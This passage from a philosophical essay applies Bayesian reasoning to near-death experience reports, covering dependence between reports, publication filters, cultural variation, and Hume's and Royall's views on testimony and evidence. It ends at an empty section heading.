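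The same limit applies to the woman in Toulouse. Baker-Hytch may be right that her details had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by luck. But if there is a 5% chance that overhearing, prior knowledge or an honest mistake of memory would produce such a story, its ratio is at most about 20. More details would raise the ratio only if she could not have picked them up in the same way. Someone who overheard a conversation about an amputation might easily get five things right instead of one.

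Making errors less probable would raise the limit. For example, an interviewer could write down the patient's account before anyone looks at the target, and a computer could choose the image without showing it to the staff. Outsiders could then check the records. A patient who identified one image out of 1,000 under those conditions would provide much better evidence than one who beat odds of a million to one in an unidentified hospital.

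## Adding up many reports

A single corroborated report is weak evidence because it could be mistaken, but there are many such reports, and weak evidence can add up. Critics usually take the reports one at a time and suggest an ordinary cause for each. Baker-Hytch objects that a large number of reports could still be strong evidence together if each is even slightly more probable with paranormal perception than without it.

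He takes his figure from McGrew and Depoe's *Natural Theology and the Uses of Argument* (2013), a paper on how to evaluate arguments for God's existence. If twenty independent pieces of evidence each favour a hypothesis by 2 to 1, together they favour it by 1,048,576 to 1, which is 2 to the twentieth power. Someone who started by giving the hypothesis one chance in a million would end up thinking it slightly more likely than not.

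The arithmetic is correct, but the result is very sensitive to the ratio assigned to each report. If the ratio is 1.05 instead of 2, twenty reports have a combined ratio of only 2.7. If it is 0.95, they cut the odds to about a third of their starting value. Researchers who collected such cases have been more cautious than a combined ratio of a million would justify. In *Do Any Near-Death Experiences Provide Evidence for the Survival of Human Personality* (1998), Williams Cook, Greyson and Stevenson called the evidence for survival "far from compelling", though they thought it deserved more attention.

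### When one cause could produce every report

The figure of a million also requires the reports to be independent. To combine two reports, we multiply the likelihood ratio of the first by the likelihood ratio of the second given the first. This second ratio compares how probable the second report is under each hypothesis once we know about the first.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. The second prediction adds much less if both friends heard the same radio forecast. Sources can also agree because they have talked to each other or have similar backgrounds. Near-death reports could agree for any of these reasons, since patients may have read Moody's book or compared stories at a conference, and they all have human brains.

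Suppose that twenty reports are certain if people survive death. If death is the end, there is a 5% chance that a single cause would produce all twenty. Otherwise they are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The first report then has a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 if death is the end, so its ratio is 1 / 0.525, or 1.9. But hearing it also makes the shared cause more probable, raising its probability given extinction from 5% to 0.05 / 0.525, or 9.5%. The second report therefore has a probability of 0.095 + 0.905 × 0.5, or about 0.55, and a ratio of only 1.83. Later reports add less and less:

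| Number of reports | Combined ratio if independent | Combined ratio with a 5% chance of a shared cause | Ratio of the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.6 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | just under 20 | 1.00002 |

The combined ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20, however many reports there are, just as the possibility of error limits the ratio for a single result.

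Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit for eyewitnesses. In their model, a witness at a police identity parade picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But the police run one parade in a hundred so badly that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. After the first few witnesses, further agreement lowers the probability of guilt, because witnesses at a fair parade would sometimes disagree. The limit matters for near-death reports too, though the drop in probability probably doesn't, because those reports are far from unanimous.

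Dependence between reports does not always weaken a case. Lydia McGrew makes this point in *Brian Blais's attempt to model dependence* (2025), part of a dispute over witnesses to the resurrection of Jesus. Someone who sees an apple and wonders whether she is hallucinating can reach out and touch it. Feeling the apple is reassuring because sight and touch usually agree if the apple is real and are less likely to agree in a hallucination. So dependence weakens a case only to the extent that the evidence would also fit together if the hypothesis were false. McGrew is right, but this doesn't remove the limit of 20. The example behind that limit already assumes that survival makes all the reports certain, and the limit comes entirely from the 5% chance that they would occur together without survival.

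5% is far too low for bare reports. Everyone who gives one has a human brain, and the evidence from fainting and drugs makes it quite likely that human brains produce similar experiences on their own. The first few bare reports therefore provide most of the evidence that such reports can provide.

Corroborated reports are more independent. The nurse in Hartford and the anaesthetist in Toulouse presumably did not confer, and a remark that a patient overheard in one hospital cannot explain a story from another. But all the cases share one unknown, which is how often overhearing, faulty memory and other ordinary processes produce a story like this. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that these processes are common enough to account for all the published cases. Then the combined ratio for her cannot exceed 10, however many such cases there are. Researchers could raise that limit by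 finding out how common the processes are, for example by recording what staff say near unconscious patients.

Baker-Hytch also relies on a point by the philosopher Roy Sorensen. The more independent reports there are of a kind of event, the more probable it is that at least one is genuine, and one genuine case would be enough. If each of 42 reports had a separate 5% chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one was genuine would be 88%. But the chances are not separate here, because if paranormal perception never occurs, none of the 42 is genuine. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that it ever occurs cannot also think there is an 88% chance that at least one of the reports is genuine.

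### Which stories reach a reader

Before a story reaches a reader, a patient has to tell it, someone has to collect it, and usually someone has to publish it. Each step can filter out some stories.

The Near-Death Experience Research Foundation (NDERF) runs a web archive that received 834 qualifying accounts between November 2011 and April 2021. Contributors had to find the website, fill in a survey in English, describe a lucid, organized experience, and score at least 7 on Greyson's scale. The foundation sensibly accepted accounts regardless of content to avoid bias, but the archive cannot include people who had nothing to report.

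Leaving those people out can reverse the result. Suppose again that survival predicts reports from 20% of cardiac arrest survivors and extinction from 15%, and treat the patients as independent. If 15 out of 100 patients give a report, an archive will contain 15 reports with a ratio of 1.33 each, for a combined ratio of 75 in favour of survival. But the 85 patients who don't give one have a ratio of 0.94 each. Including them brings the combined ratio down to 0.43, which counts against survival. If 20 of the 100 give a report, the ratio is 2.5 in favour. The evidence comes from the proportion of patients who give a report, which the archive doesn't record.

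Filters may also change what the typical experience looks like. Charland-Verville, Jourdan and colleagues (2014), in *Near-death experiences in non-life-threatening events and coma of different etiologies*, recruited volunteers through near-death associations, the media and their own research group. They compared 45 volunteers whose brains had been short of oxygen with 42 similar patients from hospital studies:

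| Feature | Volunteers | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 71% | 69% |
| Altered sense of time | 78% | 50% |
| Harmony or unity with the universe | 73% | 50% |
| Sudden understanding of everything | 58% | 26% |
| Heightened senses | 56% | 29% |
| Dead people or religious spirits | 27% | 57% |

The volunteers reported unity and understanding more often than the hospital patients did, but reported meeting the dead about half as often. Selection may not be the only reason, because the volunteers were looking back an average of 20 years, whereas the hospital patients answered within days. The volunteers had also been younger at the time, so they may have known fewer people who had died. Only two of all 190 volunteers in the study (1%) explicitly described a negative experience, whereas Michael and colleagues estimated 14% or more, so people with frightening experiences may be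 less inclined to volunteer.

Readers also filter stories. The Patheos blogger doubted Ayer's account partly because it was so unlike the rest. If we dismiss unusual accounts as delusions, the ones we keep are bound to agree.

We can correct for a filter if we know how it works. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a clever arguer whose job is to sell a closed box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things, but he chooses which ones. He might mention that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, and leave out everything that points the other way. A reader commenting on the essay suggests comparing his case with the one we would expect him to be able to make anyway. If his case is weaker than that, it counts against there being a diamond, even if every fact he mentions favours one.

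We can try this with *The Self Does Not Die*, whose second edition contains 42 corroborated reports from long cardiac arrests. The compilers were looking for accurate reports, so we need to estimate how many they would have found without paranormal perception. On the earlier estimate, American survivors alone produce about 3,750 checkable accounts in 30 years. If every accurate account reached the book, ordinary processes would need to make only about one in 90 accounts accurate to supply 42 cases. If one accurate account in ten reached it, the required rate would be 11%. That is far too high for luck, but patients might reach it by overhearing the people around them. If only one in a hundred reached it, even 3,750 accurate accounts would not be enough, though the compilers could also draw on cases from other countries. So the collection may be strong evidence or almost none, depending on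 how many accurate stories go unpublished, which nobody knows.

Pehlivanova and Greyson mention that Holden recognized a "file drawer effect", in which inaccurate perceptions are less likely to be published. They reply that any corroborated account should cast serious doubt on brain-based explanations, especially if an EEG showed no activity at the time. That would be true of a case with no reasonable ordinary explanation. But the cumulative argument is meant for cases that are individually weak, and to weigh those we need to know about the inaccurate accounts that went unpublished.

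The philosophers Effingham and Price give a comparable example from medicine. A reader learns of a study linking peanut butter to lower cholesterol, and then that the company behind it ran 999 other studies on peanut butter and other factors. If peanut butter did nothing, about 50 of the 1,000 studies would give a positive result at the usual 5% threshold, so the company would almost certainly have something to advertise. Similarly, if enough patients describe their surroundings, someone will almost certainly have an accurate description to publish.

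### A shared place, a shared brain or a shared culture

Many people find the similarity of the reports more impressive than their number. Baker-Hytch suggests that this similarity is a kind of corroboration, since strangers independently describe the dead, a loving light and a border they cannot cross.

Agreement is weaker evidence the more we should have expected it anyway. Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if we could have predicted with certainty that twenty experts would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one.

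Agreement on an arbitrary detail would be much stronger evidence. Suppose two strangers from different countries each describe a gate with seven blue hinges, and that one patient in a thousand would invent such a gate. If the gate is real and half of all visitors notice it, the second description has a likelihood ratio of 500 given the first. Agreement on a bright light is weaker evidence because people who faint or take drugs often see one too. Varied reports can help for a similar reason. Lydia McGrew argues in *Evidential Diversity and the Negation of H* (2016) that varied evidence is valuable because it fits together less well if the hypothesis is false.

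The reports might agree because the patients visited the same place, have similar brains, or grew up with the same stories. These explanations lead us to expect different patterns:

| Pattern | Shared place | Shared brain | Shared culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and leaving the body in many countries | Expected | Expected | Only if the stories have spread |
| Gods and officials from local tradition | Needs an added assumption | Needs culture to fill in the details | Expected |
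| The same experiences without danger to life | Surprising if only the dying go there | Expected | Expected |
| The same arbitrary details in unconnected cultures | Expected | Surprising | Surprising |

In *Self-reported near-death and near-death-like experiences in a Chinese online sample*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 23 accounts of near-death experiences from people recruited through social media and found a mixture of common and local features. Ten accounts mentioned a bright light, ten a sense of leaving the body and six a tunnel. Four contained imagery from Chinese afterlife traditions. One person came to a dilapidated stone gate and somehow knew it was Guimen Pass, an entrance to the underworld. Another was turned away by two people who said that Lord Chenghuang, a god of Chinese folk religion, would not receive them. Nineteen of the 23 had no religious affiliation, but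 people can know such stories without believing them.

These 23 people are a weak basis for conclusions about China. They volunteered, nobody checked their medical histories, and none of them reported a cardiac arrest as the cause. The two researchers who classified the accounts often disagreed at first about which ones contained Chinese imagery, then settled their differences by discussion. Participants who use social media may also have seen Western stories about tunnels and lights, so their accounts may not be independent of those from Western patients.

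Xue and colleagues also analysed 25 accounts of similar experiences during sleep, meditation and other situations that did not clearly threaten life. Eight of the 23 near-death accounts included dead loved ones or spiritual beings, but none of the 25 others did. This was the only difference in content that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Charland-Verville and colleagues found no such difference in a larger sample, where 39% of those who had been in a coma and 34% of those whose lives had not been in danger reported dead people or religious spirits. Even if the difference is real, it could arise because people who think they are dying have more reason to think about the dead, and not because only people close to death meet them, as a defender of survival could say.

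Older Indian cases differ much more from Western ones. *The cultural near-death experience multiverse* (Delgado-Ron, 2026) describes 16 that Satwant Pasricha and Ian Stevenson published in 1986. Messengers took people to a man with a book, who found that someone else was supposed to die and sent them back. These figures come from Hindu tradition, in which Yamraj, the king of the dead, has messengers and Chitragupta records people's deeds in a book. Pehlivanova and Greyson report a similar pattern in Iran, where people may meet Shia Imams.

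Stevenson replied that the next world may have different receptionists for different people. Travellers arriving in Delhi and New York meet customs officers who look different, and nobody concludes that one of the officers is unreal. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks variation disproves an afterlife. But if the next world can vary to suit each visitor's culture, we have less reason to expect the reports to agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it. Speaks (2006) points out in *Empirical arguments for life after death* that if life after death is the same for everyone, it doesn't explain the variation well.

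Delgado-Ron doubts that the Indian cases are comparable with modern ones. Pasricha and Stevenson came across them while looking for cases of reincarnation, did not use Greyson's scale, and could not verify the medical emergencies. Of the four people whose accounts they gave in detail, one said the experience seemed like a dream and another said he might have been asleep. These are good reasons to give the Indian cases little weight. But if we exclude accounts for seeming too much like dreams, we may also exclude cultural variation.

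Delgado-Ron also quotes an interview with Vicki, an American who lost her sight soon after birth. She said she had seen Jesus during a near-death experience, and described a beard, bare feet and a robe with a sash. When the interviewer asked whether this matched her expectations, she said she couldn't tell, because she had no mental image of Jesus. She had never seen a painting of him, but a blind person can learn from other people's descriptions that Jesus had a beard and a robe.

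We can explain most of this pattern if the brain produces the lights and the feeling of leaving the body, and culture determines whom people meet. A real afterlife can explain it too, if people perceive it through their own traditions. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need patients in unconnected cultures to describe the same arbitrary detail, one found in none of their local stories. Without such a detail, the agreement between reports has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1.

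### How surprising was the second red light?

Ayer took a match between two reports as a slight indication that his light was real. In the hospital studies, 69% of patients who had a near-death experience after oxygen loss reported a bright light. So there was about a 70% chance that another such patient would also report one, even if neither light was real. If a real light would appear to everyone, the ratio for this part of the match would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

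The colour makes the match more surprising. If one in ten of these lights looks red, the friend's mother had only about a 7% chance of reporting a red one by coincidence. A real red light would have made her report more probable, but it cannot be something nearly everyone sees, because others describe white lights. One of Moody's patients also said the light was very bright but did not hurt, while Ayer found his painful. If a real red light would have given the mother a 14% chance of reporting one, the ratio is 2, the figure used in the earlier example, where her memory doubled the chance that Ayer's experience was veridical.

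But red lights may be more common than one in ten, since a bright lamp looks red through closed eyelids. Ayer also had so many visitors in hospital that the ward sister limited their number. Any of them might have known someone who had seen a red light, crossed a river or met officials in charge of the universe, and Ayer would have had little reason to write about relatives whose memories did not match his. A ratio of 2 for the reality of the light is therefore generous, and the ratio for survival is even smaller.

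### What one more report adds

Another bare report should hardly change the beliefs of someone who already knows that thousands exist. She can confidently predict that more hospital patients will tell stories of peace and light this year, whether or not anyone survives death, so the likelihood ratio for each new story is almost exactly 1.

The ratio of 1.33 for the nurse's patient applies only before she knows how common reports are. It assumed that she expected reports from 20% of patients if people survive death and 15% if they do not. If she then learns from large studies that the true rate is about 15%, she has to use 15% on both hypotheses. Versions of survival that predicted a much higher rate have lost credence, and the remaining ones make the next patient's report no more probable than extinction does.

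The thousands of bare reports therefore amount mainly to one piece of evidence, that a minority of people who come close to death have experiences of this kind. A person should update on that fact when she learns it, so the first few stories may reasonably move a newcomer. But she should not update again each time she reads another story, because her confidence would keep growing even though the additional stories gave her little new evidence.

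If a patient identified a hidden image under strict conditions, almost everyone would be surprised. Hers would be a new kind of report, so the thousands of existing stories about lights would not make it less informative.

### The room that only some people can enter

So far the question has been what a listener should believe, but most people who have had a near-death experience are much more certain than their listeners. The Swedish writer Jens Amberts bases an argument for an afterlife on this certainty. Amberts (2022), in *Why an Afterlife Obviously Exists*, relies on four claims, which the book's abstract summarizes:

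1. The overwhelming majority of people who have a near-death experience become convinced that it was real.
2. They are convinced because it often seems more real than ordinary life.
3. They are representative of the population as a whole.
4. Millions of people have had such experiences, and perhaps tens of millions.

Meridian Magazine's *Near Death Experiences and Fundamaterialists* describes the thought experiment at the centre of the book. A sealed room contains some curious things that no instrument can observe. Occasionally, a few people chosen at random from the whole population are allowed in, and everyone else has to rely on their reports. If nearly all the visitors agreed about what they saw, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting them. According to Klaunig (2022), in *Book Review*, Amberts argues that a random group of people could hardly all be liars or all have the same religious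 bias.

He concludes that an afterlife is "empirically certain". The random selection rules out widespread lying, but not a cause that affects every visitor. Suppose the only way into the room is through a corridor full of gas that causes hallucinations. The visitors could be honest, sane and representative, and still all come out convinced of something false. Disbelieving them doesn't imply that the whole population is gullible, because anyone who breathed the gas would make the same mistake. People who nearly die are often in a similar position, because illness, injury or lack of oxygen is affecting their brains at the time.

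The claim that experiencers are representative is also doubtful. Xue and colleagues cite the intensive care study by Rousseau's team, in which near-death experiences were more closely linked to a tendency to dissociate (to feel detached from oneself or one's surroundings) than to several medical measures. People who tell researchers how certain they are may also be more certain than those who say nothing.

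Amberts accepts that many people can agree for bad reasons, so his argument depends mainly on how real the experience seems. He says that when we wake up, we can tell that waking life is more real than the dream, so we should also trust people who say that a near-death experience was more real than waking life. But a dream can seem entirely real until it ends, and we trust waking life partly because the bedroom is still there the next morning and other people can see it too. A near-death experience usually offers no such checks.

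### Whether things are probably as they seem

Richard Swinburne offers a more careful defence of trusting such experiences. In *The Existence of God* (1979), he argued that if something seems to a person to be present, it probably is, unless there is a special reason for doubt. Without a principle like this, he thought, we could never trust our senses, because checking any perception relies on others. He added a similar principle for testimony, that other people's experiences are probably as they report them. Speaks discusses a principle of testimony like this one and lists possible reasons for doubt, such as a speaker with much to gain by lying or testimony that conflicts with other testimony.

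A listener can accept the principle about testimony and still doubt the afterlife. That principle supports the claim that the patient had an experience of a light and a dead aunt, which hardly anyone disputes. To conclude that the aunt was really there, the listener also needs the principle about how things seem. Swinburne excludes from that principle experiences that occur in conditions known to be unreliable, such as under the influence of LSD. Oxygen shortage and heavy sedation appear to be such conditions.

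A dualist could object that this assumes the brain produced the experience. If the mind had left the body, the state of the brain would not matter. But the exception only removes the presumption that the experience was true, which it can do even if we don't know that the experience was false. The patient then needs other evidence that her mind had left her body. The principle also covers only what seemed to be present. Her aunt may have seemed to be there, but her belief that she will survive permanent death is an inference from the experience.

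In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James discussed mystical states, which, like near-death experiences, can involve a sense of contact with a deeper reality. He thought that people who have these states are entitled to treat them as authoritative, but that nobody else has a duty to accept them uncritically. He also thought that, because of these states, the rest of us should not assume that ordinary consciousness is the only guide to what exists.

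This seems fair as a rule about how to treat people. It would be arrogant to demand that a woman dismiss the most vivid experience of her life because someone else has a theory about it. But her evidence may not be much stronger than her listener's. Suppose that 90% of genuine visits to an afterlife would seem more real than ordinary life, and that 60% of near-death experiences produced by the brain would too. The feeling then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, both for her and for a listener who believes she had it. She could be entitled to a larger update if she remembers something she can't put into words, but she can tell him how strong her conviction is.

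The ratio would be high only if brains rarely produced such a strong sense of reality by themselves. James had experienced something like it after taking nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which he said seems to reveal profound truths that fade as the person comes round. He did not conclude that the revelations were worthless, and he warned against dismissing an experience just because it has a bodily cause. This is reasonable, since ordinary sight has a bodily cause too. But if a gas can make falsehoods or nonsense seem profoundly true, the feeling that something is true is not a reliable sign that it is.

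Pehlivanova and Greyson reply that patients who felt outside their bodies during electrical brain stimulation considered the feeling an illusion, while people with near-death experiences insist that theirs were real. Xue and colleagues also cite research on people who have had both near-death and psychedelic experiences, which found that the two can differ in how real they seem. These are good reasons not to treat the experiences as identical. They show that some disturbances of the brain seem less real than a near-death experience, but leave open whether others could seem as real. Charland-Verville and colleagues found that people who had been asleep, fainting or meditating reported experiences as intense as those of people who had been in a coma.

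Ayer is an exception to the pattern Amberts describes. He remembered the red light vividly, but gave that memory about as much weight as a sympathetic listener might have.

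## What empiricist standards of evidence allow

As an empiricist, Ayer thought that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Under Bayes' rule, any observation whose likelihood ratio is not exactly 1 changes a credence between 0 and 1, but several empiricists have proposed stricter standards of evidence. If one of them is right, a slight indication of survival might not count as evidence, in which case even a small update would be a mistake.

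### Whether survival is a meaningful claim

One such standard is the verification principle, which Ayer defended in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to this principle, a statement that is not true by definition has meaning only if some possible experience would be relevant to its truth. Ayer therefore called statements about God meaningless. Tartaglia points out that he thought the same of the atheist's denial and the agnostic's refusal to take sides, since an agnostic assumes that there is a real question to answer.

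*Logical Positivism* describes a strong and a weak version of the principle. The strong version requires that experience could settle the matter conclusively. Ayer rejected this as too restrictive and required only that some possible experience be relevant. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 is relevant to survival, as is one with a ratio of 1,000, so the weak version gives no reason to ignore evidence just because it is slight.

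In the book itself, Ayer wrote that it is self-contradictory to speak of a man surviving the annihilation of his body, and he dismissed the soul as a metaphysical entity about which nobody could form a genuine hypothesis. By August 1988 he was more open to the idea of life after death. He wrote that if people do have future lives, the easiest answer is that their experiences continue without a body, and that this theory "should appeal to radical empiricists". It extends the series of experiences that everybody already has, without adding a soul that nobody experiences.

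Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle, whose ideas Ayer had brought to Britain, already held a similar view in 1936. In *Meaning and verification*, he counted survival after death as an ordinary empirical hypothesis. He could easily imagine watching his own body's funeral and continuing to exist without a body, and he thought anyone could verify the hypothesis by following the instruction "Wait until you die!" He set aside the claim that life never ends, because the infinity involved might make it meaningless.

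Schlick held that a claim has meaning if we can describe an observation that would verify it, even if nobody can make that observation. No one in 1936 could travel behind the moon, but people could say what a traveller would see there, so statements about its far side had meaning. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had objected that no scientific experiment could disprove survival after death. Schlick replied that the same is true of many other hypotheses. He also thought that living people could have evidence for survival, since it is easy to describe events that invisible survivors would explain best. The events would have to be far more convincing than the "ridiculous happenings" at meetings of occultists, but he had no objection in principle to the kind of evidence that near-death researchers look for.

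In 1960 the philosopher of religion John Hick described survival after death as a claim that could be verified if true but not falsified if false. A person who survives death will find out, but one who doesn't will never know. Hick compared this to the claim that pi's decimal digits include three sevens in a row. Someone might find them, but no finite search could show that they are not there.

This asymmetry is consistent with the rule that if an observation would support a hypothesis, its absence must count against it. The rule applies only to someone who can notice the absence, and a person who tests survival by waiting until death can observe only one result, that they survived. The living, however, can notice that a patient has nothing to report, or that a stroke has taken away someone's memories, and such observations can make survival less probable without refuting it.

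Ayer wrote that if a person's experiences simply continued without a body after she died, that would be a triumph for dualism, but she would still have no good reason to think of herself as a spiritual substance.

The verification principle has few defenders today, and Ayer himself later said of logical positivism that "nearly all of it was false". The claim that people survive death is meaningful whether or not the principle is right. But being meaningful is a very low standard, and Schlick gave "Rivers flow uphill" as an example of a statement that is meaningful but false.

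### Hume's rule and his maxim

Near-death reports are testimony, and the best-known attempt to limit what testimony can establish is David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748). Hume holds that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". His maxim about miracles is that testimony cannot establish one unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

Hume's rule supports small updates. Someone who proportions her belief to the evidence has to respond to weak evidence with a small change, and she would break the rule by ignoring it as well as by overreacting. The maxim is about when testimony establishes something, which Hume seems to have understood as making it more probable than not. In Bayesian form, testimony establishes an event only if

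P(event) × P(testimony if it happened) > P(no event) × P(testimony if it did not happen)

The left side is the probability that the event happened and the witness reported it. The right side is the probability that the witness reported it although it did not happen. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Earman argues that on this reading the maxim is almost a tautology, because it means that testimony makes an event's probability greater than one half only if it makes it greater than one half. He adds that everyone in the eighteenth-century debate, including the defenders of miracles, already agreed that a miracle needs strong evidence.

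Hume's rule and his maxim give different answers about the woman in Toulouse who described an amputation in the next operating theatre. On the earlier estimate, her story favours paranormal perception by at most about 20 to 1. That is not enough to establish paranormal perception for someone who starts with a credence of 1%, so by Hume's maxim they should still think that it probably does not occur. But by his rule their credence should rise, to as much as 17%, and the maxim does not rule out this increase.

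Hume's way of weighing testimony also has a problem. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, imagines a newspaper that reports the winning number in a 1,000-ticket lottery with 99% accuracy. I hold ticket 718, and the paper prints 718. The chance of an error was 1%, ten times the chance that 718 would win, so on a natural reading of Hume's maxim I should not believe the report. But an error could have produced any of 999 wrong numbers, so the chance that 718 would lose and still be printed was only about 0.001%. The chance that it would win and be printed was 0.099%, so I should be 99% sure that I have won.

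Millican concludes that we should compare the probability of the event with that of a false report of that particular event, not of false reports in general. This makes it harder to dismiss all reports at once, but it doesn't always make the witness more credible. Suppose the newspaper prints 718 whenever it makes a mistake. The chance of a false report of 718 is then about 1%, and my confidence that I have won should fall from 99% to 9%.

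If a failing brain usually produces lights, dead relatives and a sense of leaving the body, a report of these experiences is weak evidence that the patient perceived something real. Correctly naming a hidden image chosen at random from 1,000 would be stronger evidence, because a mistaken patient could name any of the other 999.

Hume thought that uniform experience counted against miracles, since nobody has seen a dead man come back to life. He compared people who hear of something outside their experience to an Indian prince who refused to believe in ice. Earman replies that the prince must have seen steam condense and molten metal harden, so he had some reason to think that water might become solid too. He then asks why near-death experiences should not provide a similar analogy for resurrection. This analogy is weak because the prince had seen metal harden, but nobody has seen a person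 return after the permanent loss of all brain function, which revived patients did not suffer.

Earman also reads Hume as giving miracles a probability of exactly zero, in which case no testimony could matter. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, disputes this, and one of Hume's examples supports him. Hume said he would accept that the whole earth had been dark for eight days in 1600 if authors and travellers from every country agreed about it. But he said that if all the doctors and courtiers of Elizabeth I had sworn that she died, was buried for a month and then returned to the throne, he would have concluded that she had faked her death.

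### Whether many reports can do what one cannot

Sorensen's point about independent reports is also a reply to Hume. According to Bonevac's *The Argument from Miracles*, Sorensen argued in 1983 that Hume's reasoning supports only "case-by-case skepticism", so a person can doubt each report and still think that at least one is probably true.

Earman worked out when this reply succeeds. In the simplest case, many witnesses report the same event, and they don't have to be reliable in the everyday sense. Suppose each witness would report the event with a probability of 80% if it happened and 60% if it did not. Each report would then multiply the odds of the event by 1.33, and 50 independent witnesses who all reported it would multiply the odds by about 1.8 million. An event that started with one chance in a million would end up more probable than not.

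Corroborated near-death reports are about different events in different hospitals, which makes the mathematics less favourable. Earman proved that a second report makes it more probable that at least one of the events was genuine if three conditions hold:

- The witnesses are independent.
- Each is more likely to report an event if it happened than if it did not.
- One genuine event would make another more probable.

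The third condition is easy to accept here, because if one patient really saw through a wall, it would be less surprising that others did too. But even if all three conditions hold, further reports need not bring the probability close to 1, whereas further reports from witnesses to a single event would.

Earman does not think that results like these should make anyone believe in alien abduction, although many Americans say that aliens have abducted them. Even hundreds of millions of such reports would not convince him, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. His main reason is that the reports are not independent, because people have seen the same television programmes. He adds that one would also have to rule out that human beings are "hard wired" to have such experiences. Both doubts apply to near-death reports, and the evidence from fainting and drugs makes the second more serious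 there than it is for abductions. Earman admits that his view of abductions is a personal opinion that only difficult empirical work could support. A skeptic about near-death reports should admit the same about any estimate of how often patients overhear things.

The number of people the stories come from also matters. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses a man called Henry who tells one improbable story after another. Each story can support only the event it describes, but all of them support the hypothesis that Henry is a liar. For a similar reason, ten striking cases from ten doctors are better evidence than ten from a single doctor, who may be honest but careless about checking.

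### What to believe and what to do

The statistician Richard Royall, in his 1997 book *Statistical Evidence*, separated three questions that people often treat as one:

1. Which hypothesis does this observation favour, and by how much?
2. What should I believe now?
3. What should I do now?

He illustrated them with a medical test. Suppose that 95% of people with a disease test positive, as do 2% of people without it, and that one person in 1,000 has the disease. A positive result is 47.5 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, so it is strong evidence of the disease. Yet a patient who tests positive has only a 4.5% chance of being ill, because the disease is so rare. Whether to treat her depends on that probability and on how dangerous the disease and the treatment are.

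The nurse who gave survival a 2% chance before interviewing a patient can ask the same questions about a near-death report:

| Question | What the answer depends on | Positive test | Near-death report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hypothesis does it favour? | Likelihood ratio | Disease, by 47.5 to 1 | Survival, by 1.33 to 1 |
| What should I believe? | Ratio and prior | 4.5% chance of disease | 2.65% chance of survival |
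| What should I do? | Posterior and what is at stake | Perhaps a second test | Depends on the decision |

A small update answers only the first two questions. Suppose the nurse would give £20 to a hidden-target study as soon as her credence in survival passed 2.5%, but would leave her savings to a spirit medium only if it reached 50%. The report should then lead her to give the £20 but not to change her will. For most purposes she can go on planning as if death were the end, because a shift of 0.65 percentage points rarely changes which option is best.

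Philosophers often call this policy of treating a claim as true when making plans "acceptance", and it allows a more charitable reading of Ayer's retraction. He may have meant by his "conviction" that he accepted that death would be the end of him. That acceptance could have stayed the same while his credence fell slightly. But "slightly weakened" would be an odd way to describe such a policy, so the August sentence, at least, seems to be about a degree of belief.

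Royall also proposed judging the strength of a ratio by comparing it to draws from an urn that contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones. Each ball goes back before the next draw, so every white ball favours the all-white urn by 2 to 1. Three in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall called fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he called strong. A near-death report with a ratio of 1.33 is weaker evidence than a single white ball.

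Royall's first question is attractive partly because people with different priors can usually agree on the answer. Survival is a partial exception, because the likelihood ratio for a near-death report depends on how a person divides her credence among versions of survival. In the urn example, each hypothesis gives a definite probability of drawing a white ball.

### Extraordinary claims

Skeptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The idea is older than Hume's essay. Earman quotes Peter Annet, an English critic of Christianity, who wrote in 1744 that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof".

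The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is best understood as a statement about priors. A claim is extraordinary for someone if she gives it a very low prior, and evidence is extraordinary if its likelihood ratio is very high. To make a claim more probable than not, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio greater than the prior odds against the claim.

Evidence can be extraordinary in this sense without being strange. When the newspaper printed 718, the ratio in favour of my having won was about 99,000, because the paper would hardly ever print that number if I had lost. So I can reasonably believe in a one-in-1,000 piece of luck because of a few digits in a local paper. Strange evidence can also have a low ratio. Ayer's story of the ministers of space is bizarre, but that does not make it much more probable if people survive death than if they do not.

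Speaks gives an example of an explanation that we reject only because its prior probability is low. He arrives at his class on time, and one explanation is that aliens brought him in their spaceship. This explanation predicts his arrival, but nobody takes it seriously, because nobody had any reason to think that aliens transport professors.

On this reading, the slogan sets a standard for believing an extraordinary claim, but it still allows ordinary evidence to make the claim more probable. If ordinary evidence counted for nothing, it could never accumulate, because each piece would leave the credence unchanged. A skeptic can accept that a near-death report slightly raises the probability of survival after death and still correctly say that the report falls far short of the evidence she would need to believe in it.

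The slogan also cannot settle the dispute between skeptics and believers, because they disagree about which claims are extraordinary. Of the two people described earlier who differ about God, one gives survival a probability of about 25% and the other 1.8%. The first needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to reach a probability of 50%, and the second needs about 55. A ratio of 10 would therefore be enough for the first person to think survival more likely than not, but not for the second, and neither would be applying the wrong standard.

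### Risky and severe tests

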